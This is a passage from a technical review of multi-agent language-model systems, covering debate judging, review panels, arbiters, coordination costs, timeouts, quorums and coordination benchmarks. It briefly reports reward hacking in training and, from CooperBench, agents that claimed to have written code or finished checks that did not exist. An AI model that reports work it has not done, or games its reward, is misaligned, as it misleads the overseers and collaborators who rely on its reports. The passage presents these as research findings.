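Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the largest recent comparison of human and model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges chose one statement from each pair before reading the debate and again afterward.

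To test whether debate could correct false beliefs, the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with one. For example, a person who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept a false statement that US policy in the 1970s only explored the idea.

Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help; accuracy was 51.3% before it and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is substantial, but judges were still only about 8 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

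The results for models depended on the model and on its starting beliefs. In one version, the models had only their own knowledge. In the other, the prompt gave half of them a correct belief about the topic and the other half a false one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five commercial models.

| Judge | Own knowledge, before | Own knowledge, after | Assigned belief, before | Assigned belief, after |
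|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

Three of these ten changes are statistically significant, and all are improvements: GPT-5.2 with its own knowledge, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs. Small open models did worse. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with only its own knowledge.

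The title therefore somewhat overstates the contrast between people and models. Models that started with 85% to 93% of answers correct had much less room to improve than people, who started at 41%. With assigned beliefs, the models also started near 50%, and two of the five improved by 7 to 10 points, compared with 16 for people. It's also unclear whether a false belief in a prompt is comparable to one a person holds, because a model may treat it as an instruction to keep defending that belief.

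According to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, the researchers acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves without having outside specialists check them, and that the questions tested specific knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. The judges were also weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results don't show how well those models would judge.

Debate may prove more useful in training than in review. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained through debate did less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) than models trained with a standard method that uses feedback from another model.

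### Voting or forcing agreement

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges, comparing voting with discussion. A majority vote among people was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers calculated both results from answers people had given separately. In groups that then discussed the question, accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

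Human judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of answers reached that level. A team with human reviewers could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges started with the correct belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, although a simple vote would have kept the right answer. Across panels with assigned beliefs, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 50.5% to 53.8% after the debate, which is within the range of chance. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

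When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of majority judges. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, minority judges were more likely to give up a correct belief (25.8%) than to correct a false one (17.7%), even though those with correct beliefs had reported more confidence.

When seven judges came from different models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to correct a false belief than to abandon a correct one. Carro and colleagues had also given these judges different personal backgrounds in their prompts, so the benefit may not come only from mixing models.

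This is harder to reconcile with Wei and colleagues, who found that discussion did not make varied panels more accurate. The difference may come from the tasks, since a judge who has the wrong answer to a factual question can recognise a good argument for the right one, but there may be no fact that settles how good a paper is. Discussion can also make mixed groups less accurate on factual tasks. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had models exchange arguments over several rounds and found that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often switched from correct answers to incorrect ones.

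These results, like POIROT's, support collecting verdicts before any discussion. If the team also records those first verdicts, an arbiter can see who later changed their mind and ask what new evidence persuaded them.

### An arbiter that can check

An arbiter can reduce a veto's false alarms while keeping detection high. In the example with three independent reviewers, suppose any objection goes to an arbiter, which upholds 90% of justified objections and 25% of false alarms. The team then catches 84.2% of faults (0.936 × 0.9) and blocks 12.2% of sound scripts (0.488 × 0.25). A majority vote would block almost as many sound scripts but catch only 64.8% of faults.

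The result depends heavily on the arbiter's accuracy. If the arbiter upheld a random half of the objections, the team would catch only 46.8% of faults, fewer than a single reviewer. An arbiter that runs on the same model as the reviewers may also accept their false alarms, unless it looks at evidence they did not use.

GitHub's Copilot code review offers both voting and arbitration, in three tiers described in Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Lite groups the reports of four reviewers by issue and publishes a comment only if enough of them flagged that issue. Balanced has three reviewers and another agent that checks their findings. Max has eight reviewers from three models and another agent that checks and combines their findings.

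The checking agent can open files outside the proposed change. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer predicted a crash if the app couldn't find a product. Another file contained code to handle that case, so Copilot could dismiss the warning. A vote would have been decided by how many reviewers gave the same warning.

GitHub estimates that Lite caught 57% of issues, Balanced 61% and Max 67%. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the decision rule, because a typical Balanced review cost six times as much as a Lite review. GitHub also tested Max only on changes inside GitHub and Microsoft, while it tested Lite and Balanced on outside projects as well.

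GitHub ran a separate test with spending fixed at $3 per review. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in 219 proposed changes, while the best arrangement with one model caught 61.3%. Song's experiment did not settle whether adding a second model was better than another review by the stronger one. GitHub's result favours adding a second model, though the gain is only about 5 percentage points.

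Anthropic used an arbiter on a larger scale when it had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Anthropic does not report how often this arbiter was wrong.

An arbiter also can't uphold an objection that nobody has made. In the sales example, one critic has to suspect that grouping drops undated records. The arbiter can then check the file, even if the other two critics approved the script.

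## What a team of agents costs in tokens and delay

Coordination overhead is the extra tokens, turns or time a team uses compared with one agent on the same task. A reviewer, for example, uses tokens and time that the author agent could have spent on the work. A fair comparison therefore gives one agent the same budget as the team, but many tests don't. At Isotopes AI, a team of agents took two to four times as long as the single agent it outperformed.

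*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on nine sets of problems. The teams used 1.2 to 220 times as many input tokens and 2 to 22 times as many output tokens. On school maths problems, a team used 35 times as many input tokens and 13 times as many output tokens as one agent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team solved 94.6% of these problems and the single agent solved 93.8%.

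Teams of agents showed larger gains with older models. On a set of short programming tasks, the developers of one team reported a gain of 16 percentage points with ChatGPT, while Gao and colleagues measured a gain of 1.2 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because the newer model already solved 79.6% of these tasks alone. Teams still outperformed a single agent on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but they used 220 times as many input tokens there. The comparison didn't include a single agent given that many tokens, which could have tried each problem many times.

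### One agent and a team on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to make the comparison fair. They gave every system the same prompts and tools, and matched the budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. The latest version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There are five designs:

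- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work without communicating, and the system combines their answers.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another over several rounds until they settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

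The table shows how many turns each design took and how often it succeeded.

| Design | Turns | Overhead | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The overhead column counts extra turns relative to a single agent. A centralised team takes 27.7 turns and a single agent takes 7.2, so the team's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. If the token budget is fixed, more turns means fewer tokens for each. A single agent has about 670 tokens per turn (4,800 / 7.2), and a hybrid team has about 110.

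The paper is inconsistent about how well the token budgets matched. It reports that success per 1,000 tokens was five times lower for hybrid teams than for single agents. With equal budgets, it should have fallen only 3%, as the success rate did. The matching may therefore have covered only some of the tokens, in which case the teams had more tokens to use and the comparison favours them.

Even so, most designs did no better on average than one agent. Results varied widely between tasks and are shown here as the percentage of successful attempts. The whole numbers are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

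| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 55 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 21 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Decentralised teams only slightly beat the single agent on office work (66.4%) and web research (34.7%). The big gain is in financial analysis, which is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read company filings while a second follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings.

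The planning tasks don't divide this way, because each step changes the materials available for the next. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two agents added messages without doing any useful work.

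Reviewing a script is more like the financial task than the planning task, because several critics can read it at once. Repairing it is closer to planning, because one change can affect the next. But none of the five designs consists of an author agent and a separate critic, so the study is only indirect evidence about review.

### Does a strong agent still gain from a team?

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task. The rule comes from a statistical model, in which the effect of more agents is proportional to

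0.040 − 0.236 × P.

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression equals zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, a success rate of about 45%.

This threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data don't establish whether it is positive. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from just six benchmarks. The analysis still finds higher success rates on tasks where a single agent does well, but that would also be true if easy tasks were easier for everybody, so it doesn't show that teams stop helping.

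The rule was right for 15 of 16 new combinations of model and benchmark. But the rate for each combination rests on 20 problems, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The earlier results also include exceptions, such as the decentralised teams that improved on a single agent's 62.9% in office work. The rule is a reasonable warning against adding agents to a task that a single agent already does well, but 45% shouldn't be treated as a cut-off.

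Centralised teams did better at web research with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse, for all three companies' models. For code review, Cloudflare instead uses its strongest model as coordinator and cheaper models as reviewers. That choice may still be right, because judging a list of findings differs from directing a web search, but it would be worth testing.

### What the 17-fold error figure measures

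The most widely quoted figures from this study are error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised teams. Both are still in the latest version, but they can't mean that teams gave 17 or 4 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed in 53.4% of attempts.

An earlier version of the paper defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The success rates above give a ratio of 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18, for independent teams and 53.7 / 53.4, or 1.01, for centralised ones. The latest version calls the larger figures "trace-level" amplification. Kim and colleagues estimate them from the tokens in the agents' logs and say they measure how coordination failures build up as agents interact.

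That description is hard to apply to the independent teams, because their agents don't communicate and the same paper records no coordination failures for them. The trace-level figure also did not predict success after controlling for the other measures (p = 0.66).

The paper's direct counts of mistakes are easier to interpret. Designs in which agents checked one another's work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, while independent teams made 4.6% more of these errors than a single agent. Centralised teams left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases. These results support having an orchestrator check the work, but the benefit is far smaller than one might infer from the drop from 17.2 to 4.4.

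### Waiting for the slowest reviewer

Running reviewers in parallel saves less time than one might expect, because the team has to wait for the slowest one before it can combine their findings.

Suppose seven reviewers start together and each takes 2 minutes on average. Suppose also that their times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. With seven reviewers at work, the first finishes after 2/7 of a minute on average. An exponential wait has no memory, so the other six can be treated as if they had just started, and the next one finishes after another 2/6 of a minute. Adding up all seven waits gives

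2 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 5.2 minutes.

Running the seven reviews one after another would take 14 minutes, so running them in parallel is still much faster. But 2 of the 5.2 minutes go to waiting for the last reviewer after the other six have finished. With three reviewers, the average wait is 3.7 minutes.

Each round of revision adds to the delay. If the author agent has to revise the sales script twice, the reviewers examine three versions, and review alone takes 15.6 minutes. The author's repairs add more time, because the reviewers can't start on a new version until it is ready.

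A time limit shortens the longest waits. If the team stops waiting after 5 minutes, as Cloudflare does for most of its reviewers, the average wait in this example falls from 5.2 to 4.2 minutes. But 45% of rounds then go ahead without at least one reviewer's report, and the missing report could be the one about undated records.

Real review times won't follow this distribution exactly. They may also be correlated, since an overloaded provider can slow every reviewer at once. In that case, a backup reviewer on the same service wouldn't help.

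### Limits on speed-up

Computer engineers have studied these delays for decades, because a job divided among many machines has the same problem. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether their rules also apply to agents. The main one is Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster s workers can finish a job than one worker:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

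Here p is the share of the work that the workers can do at the same time. If p is 50%, the speed-up cannot exceed 2, however many workers join.

In the review example, suppose the author agent also needs 5 minutes for repairs. Seven reviews in sequence, followed by repairs, take 19 minutes, and the 14 minutes of review can be split among seven reviewers. If each reviewer took 2 minutes, the process would take 7 minutes, so Amdahl's law gives a maximum speed-up of 2.7. But the slowest of the seven takes 5.2 minutes on average, so the process takes 10.2 minutes and the speed-up is only 1.9.

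Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents three coding jobs, each with 20 subtasks. Each job had three versions. In the first, 18 subtasks were independent; in the second, 10 formed a chain; and in the third, 16 depended on one another. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up for five agents to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. The teams ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

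In the first experiment, the researchers decided in advance which agent would do each subtask. Jobs with mostly independent subtasks sped up the most, as the law predicts, and jobs with long chains of dependent subtasks sped up very little. In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and discussed who should do what. This cut the median speed-up from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team that organised itself took longer than one agent.

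The agents that chose their own work edited the same files at the same time, overwrote one another's code and started subtasks before the code those subtasks depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests during a run was 19, compared with 4 when assignments were fixed. The teams that chose their own work also sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked without finishing anything.

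Fixed assignments had one disadvantage. A straggler, an agent so slow that the others must wait for it, delayed the team longer because no other agent could take over its work. The median difference between the slowest agent's time and the average time in each round was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds with self-chosen ones. The time saved by self-chosen assignments was evidently too small to make up for the confusion.

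The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-organising teams, because the researchers divided the work for the other teams and nobody counted the time that took. An agent acting as leader would need tokens to do the same, and could do it badly. Review work is fairly easy to divide in advance, though, because a developer can decide once that one agent checks security and another checks totals.

On jobs with long chains, teams with fixed assignments used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast. When agents chose their own work, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

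### Letting agents take over slow work

A later paper, *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), presents LATTE, a method meant to combine the order of fixed assignments with the flexibility of self-chosen ones. A lead agent divides the job into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. Four workers then carry out the subtasks whose prerequisites are complete.

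The plan can change during the work. Workers can propose new subtasks, and an idle worker can claim any subtask that is ready. If an assigned worker shows no activity for several rounds, the software alerts the lead, which can return the subtask to the queue for another worker. The lead can also order a check of any result that looks risky.

The researchers tested LATTE on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library. They compared it with four other designs for teams of five, in 300 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table gives averages over completed runs.

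| Design | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Decentralised team | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Fixed plan | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT (fixed job roles) | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

LATTE's clearest advantage over the decentralised team is that it uses fewer tokens. Its leads in accuracy and speed could be due to chance. Much of the saving probably comes from activating agents only when there is work for them, since LATTE's agents were active in 49% of rounds and the decentralised team's in all of them. LATTE's agents also overwrote one another's work about 4 times per run, compared with 35 times in the decentralised team.

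LATTE also reduced the longest delays. The slowest 5% of assigned subtasks each took more than 294 seconds with a fixed plan and more than 130 seconds with LATTE. The average fell from 75.6 to 39.2 seconds. These times are for single subtasks, not whole jobs, and the paper gives them only for these two designs.

Mieczkowski and colleagues credit the reduction to reassigning slow work, which the lead did in 36% of runs. That is probably part of the explanation, but LATTE's plans also grew to include more subtasks than the fixed plans had. If those subtasks were smaller pieces of the same job, each would take less time even without reassignment. Testing a version of LATTE that can add subtasks but not reassign them would separate the two effects.

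The lead ordered extra checks in 19% of runs, mostly the difficult ones. This is an attractive way to limit the tokens and delay that review adds, because the team doesn't use a critic when the work seems straightforward. But it depends on the lead recognising which work is risky, and a sales script that passes six tests would look quite safe. The experiment doesn't show how many faults these checks caught.

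LATTE is good evidence about how to run a team efficiently, but its comparison didn't include an agent working alone either, so it doesn't show that the jobs needed a team.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic's search of open-source projects for security flaws is the best case for a large team among these experiments. It used 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, with a shared forum, peer review and an arbiter. The agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Anthropic's usual method, in which separate agents each search an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

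The team used about 102,000 tokens per flaw and the separate agents about 310,000, but this difference came largely from where each could search. The team could look wherever flaws were easy to find, while the separate agents could search only the core directories of each project. Roughly half of the team's flaws were outside those directories. When Anthropic counted only the flaws inside them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The separate agents could also have been allowed to search elsewhere.

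The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible therefore has a good reason to use both methods. The team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate until the end, which suggests that many remained.

The experiment can't show how much the peer review helped, because Anthropic didn't run the same 45 agents without it. The agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped more. A fuller test would give separate agents 27 million tokens and the whole of each project, then send their findings to the same arbiter.

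Searching for flaws also suits a large team unusually well, because an agent that overlooks one doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic tested a job in which agents depend more on each other's work by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but added few of them to the game, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview added most of theirs, mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the groups produced poor games, with confusing controls and action too fast for a person to follow.

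## Duplicate work, repeated messages and peers that do not answer

The seven reviewers in the last section were sometimes slow, but they all eventually answered. Real agents can also stop for good, because a provider has gone down, an account has run out of credit or a machine has restarted. A team that waits indefinitely for an answer may never finish, but if it gives the task to another agent, the first may still be working on it.

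### Telling a slow agent from a dead one

Suppose a coordinator asks a critic to review the sales script and has heard nothing after five minutes. The critic may have crashed, or it may be about to answer. The coordinator can't tell which, because in both cases it has sent one message and received none. Any rule that makes it give up on a crashed critic after five minutes will also make it give up on a slow one, but if it never gives up on a slow critic, it will wait forever for a crashed one.

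With a guaranteed time limit, an agent could tell a crashed critic from a slow one. If every working critic finished within 10 minutes and every message arrived within one minute, 12 minutes of silence after sending a request would prove that the critic had crashed. Agents have no such guarantee, because a review can take longer than usual when the code is long or the provider is busy.

In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that all working processes in a group will reach the same decision if even one process may crash. In their model, steps and messages can take any amount of time, although every message to a working process eventually arrives.

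The proof starts from a situation in which both outcomes, such as sending the sales report and holding it back, are still possible. At some point, a single step by one agent would settle the matter. That agent may have crashed, so the procedure has to let the others continue without waiting indefinitely for its step. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that there is always some pattern of delays that keeps both outcomes open forever. The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't mean that groups usually fail to agree. Procedures that use random choices or rely on some limit to the delays can avoid this result.

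Chandra and Toueg (1996) worked out how reliable a timeout has to be. They gave each process a failure detector, a fallible component that lists the peers it suspects have crashed. If most processes keep working, they can always agree as long as, eventually, every crashed process is on all the lists and at least one working process is on none of them. A detector can meet these conditions by lengthening its timeout whenever a suspect turns out to be alive, provided that delays eventually stay below some limit, even an unknown one. Until the conditions hold, false suspicions can delay a decision but can't lead to two conflicting ones, because each decision needs a majority and any two majorities share a member.

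A longer time limit causes fewer false alarms about working reviewers, but the team waits longer when a reviewer has crashed. In the last section's example, a working reviewer took 2 minutes on average, with a few reviews taking much longer. About 8.2% of its reviews would run past a 5-minute limit, but only 0.7% would run past a 10-minute one. If 2% of requests go to a crashed reviewer, 80% of timeouts are false alarms with the 5-minute limit, compared with 25% with the 10-minute limit.

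### One review request, two repairs

A false alarm matters when the team acts on it. In this example, the coordinator attaches a copy of the sales report to its request and waits five minutes.

| Time | What happens | Total in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The coordinator asks a critic to review the report | $470,000 |
| 10:05 | It has no answer, so it resends the request, and a second session of the critic starts | $470,000 |
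| 10:06 | The first session answers that undated sales worth $30,000 are missing | $470,000 |
| 10:07 | The maintainer adds a line for $30,000 of undated sales | $500,000 |
| 10:10 | The second session, reading the original copy, reports the same fault in different words | $500,000 |
| 10:11 | The maintainer adds another line for $30,000 | $530,000 |

Both reviews were correct, and either repair alone would have been right. Paddo's log of second reviews includes a real bug of this type, in which code counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

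A message identifier lets the software recognise a repeat. The coordinator numbers the request 17 and uses the same number when it resends the request, and each answer carries that number too. The maintainer's software records that it has acted on request 17, so it ignores the 10:10 answer. If each attempt had a new number, the software could not match the repeat to the original. The record must be stored outside the maintainer's session so that a restart does not erase it.

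Identifiers work less well for reviews than for payments, because two answers to one request can differ. In Song's experiment, two fresh Claude sessions shared only about half of their findings, so discarding the second answer could lose a fault that the first missed. The coordinator could instead compare the two lists and pass on only the new findings, but it would then have to recognise the same fault described in different words.

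An idempotent action has the same effect whether an agent carries it out once or several times. Setting `dropna=False` in the script is idempotent, because doing it again changes nothing, but adding a line for $30,000 is not. An idempotent repair can also be repeated safely if the maintainer crashes after making it but before recording it, a case that identifiers can miss. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no idempotent version, so the service that carries them out has to check for repeats.

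Leases help stop two agents from working on the same repair. A lease gives one agent the sole right to a task for a limited time, say ten minutes. The agent renews it while working. If the agent crashes, the lease runs out and another agent can take over.

An expired lease doesn't prove that the agent holding it has stopped working. If a call to the model takes 12 minutes, the first agent may finish after its lease has expired and overwrite its successor's repair with its own. The software can prevent this by numbering the leases and rejecting any change that carries an old number.

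A heartbeat is a short signal that an agent's software sends at regular intervals. If the coordinator expects one every 30 seconds, it can suspect a crash after two minutes of silence and still let a long review continue as long as its heartbeats arrive. But an agent that has misread the request, or keeps repeating a command that fails, can also keep sending heartbeats. Checking for progress, such as a new finding or a finished file, would be more informative.

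LATTE, the method in which agents share a changing plan, combines several of these ideas. Its software checks for inactive workers, and when two workers claim the same subtask, it assigns the subtask to one of them. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that LATTE's agents wrote to the same function at the same time about once per run, compared with 11.5 times in a decentralised team. LATTE's agents also discarded less text, 5,236 characters per run compared with 78,062. Part of this improvement must come from having fewer agents active at once, and the experiment didn't test the individual mechanisms.

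Duplicate work can also be useful. In their earlier paper, Mieczkowski and colleagues point to MapReduce, a system for processing large amounts of data, which starts extra copies of slow tasks and uses whichever result arrives first. Agents can safely duplicate a review that only reads the script, but for a repair, a lease or an idempotent change is better.

### Going ahead with three of five

Another way to deal with missing reviewers is to proceed without them. A quorum is the number of answers that a team needs before it can decide. Suppose each of five reviewers answers in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least three answer is

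0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 99.1%.

A team that requires replies from all five peers will miss its deadline in 41% of rounds, compared with fewer than 1% if it requires only three.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers fail independently. If all five use one provider that is down 10% of the time, and they always answer otherwise, the chance of getting at least three answers is only 90%. Reviewers from different providers may therefore make a team more reliable even if they find much the same faults.

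Quorums come from systems in which several machines hold copies of the same data, so any three answers are enough. Reviewers with different jobs are not interchangeable in this way. Suppose only one of the five can open the sales file and count the records. If the team waits until the deadline and then proceeds with at least three answers, that reviewer is missing from 9.6% of the decisions. If it proceeds as soon as three have answered, and all five are equally fast, that reviewer is missing from 40%.

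The remaining reviews could all be favourable, and the report would go out with $30,000 missing. The quorum rule should therefore name any reviewer whose check nobody else can do. If that reviewer doesn't answer, the team can wait longer, start a replacement with the same tools, or mark the report as unchecked, but it shouldn't count the silence as approval.

### Two agents, two features

Agents that do answer can still fail to coordinate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 coding tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent in a pair had to add one feature to the same version of a library. The features were compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions made conflicting changes to the code.

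The two agents worked on separate copies of the code and couldn't see each other's changes. They could send messages, which appeared in the other agent's next prompt. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed every test. For comparison, a single agent wrote both features.

The table gives success rates in percent. The single-agent column is calculated from the paper's counts of successful tasks.

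| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 25.9 | 27.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

On average, one agent succeeded in 31.9% of the tasks, while two agents that could exchange messages succeeded in 17.1%, a relative drop of about 46%. The paper reports the loss as 30%, 41% and about 50% in different places, partly because it uses different measures. All five models did worse with two agents than with one.

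Messages made no significant difference to success, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. They helped agents avoid editing the same lines, and with GPT-5 they raised the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary merge from 13.9% to 20.4%. But software could resolve many of the conflicts automatically, and after that step the pass rate was 27.9% with or without messages.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one case, two agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed the values their code should use, and the result failed. Early planning was still associated with fewer merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% of other runs. The pattern held at nearly every level of difficulty, but agents that plan early may also be better at the task in other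 ways.

Neither agent could run the combined code before submitting its work. In a real project, a maintainer would merge the changes, run both sets of tests and send any failures back to be fixed. CooperBench is therefore good evidence that agents coordinate poorly through messages alone, but it doesn't show that a team with a maintainer would lose as much performance.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than average. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 46, so it is unclear how many runs each one covers.

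We would expect some decline if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. A success rate of 68.6% with two features means that each works about 83% of the time, if they succeed independently. At that rate, three features would all work 57% of the time, and four would all work 47% of the time. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that larger teams also coordinated worse.

### Questions without answers and claims without evidence

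Khatua and colleagues used a language model to look for three kinds of fault in the messages:

- **Repetition:** an agent sends the same status report again, with little or no new information.
- **Unresponsiveness:** an agent ignores a direct question or gives a vague reply.
- **False claims:** an agent describes code or finished work that doesn't exist.

The model had to quote at least two passages as evidence and could mark at most one fault per conversation, so its counts probably understate the problem.

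In one conversation, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply. Both agents then kept working from assumptions that may have been incompatible. A heartbeat check wouldn't have caught the problem, because the silent agent was still working. The coordinator would have to track unanswered questions and stop the work that depends on them.

In another run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other agent had relied on the promise because it couldn't see its partner's copy. The paper recommends that agents paste the relevant code into the message and test the combined work before calling it finished. Both suggestions are sensible, but Khatua and colleagues didn't test them.

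Most failures had causes other than silence. The researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and attributed 26% to breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the largest group, 42%, an agent had clearly explained its plan, but its partner carried on as if that work weren't happening. In one of these runs, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, but its own code took no account of the partner's changes. Confirming that every message was delivered would not prevent failures like this.

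### When identical agents make the same choice

CooperBench tested models from 2025. Anthropic used newer models in the game-building test described in the last section. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository.

In an early version, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive on its own. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

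As groups grew, a smaller proportion of proposed changes reached the game, and the decline was steepest with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by working in separate files, but CooperBench showed that parts that merge cleanly may still not work together.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. In one version it only told the agents to form teams, in another it specified the teams, such as programming, art and play-testing, and in a third it made one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The results differed little. This is further evidence that a role name has little effect by itself, since even the chief executive's authority existed only in the prompt.

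Similar behaviour is especially harmful when agents retry. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. At 30 requests per second each, ten programs could send that many in a little over two hours. Anthropic doesn't report how many separate jobs the agents had, so the share of jobs accepted is unknown.

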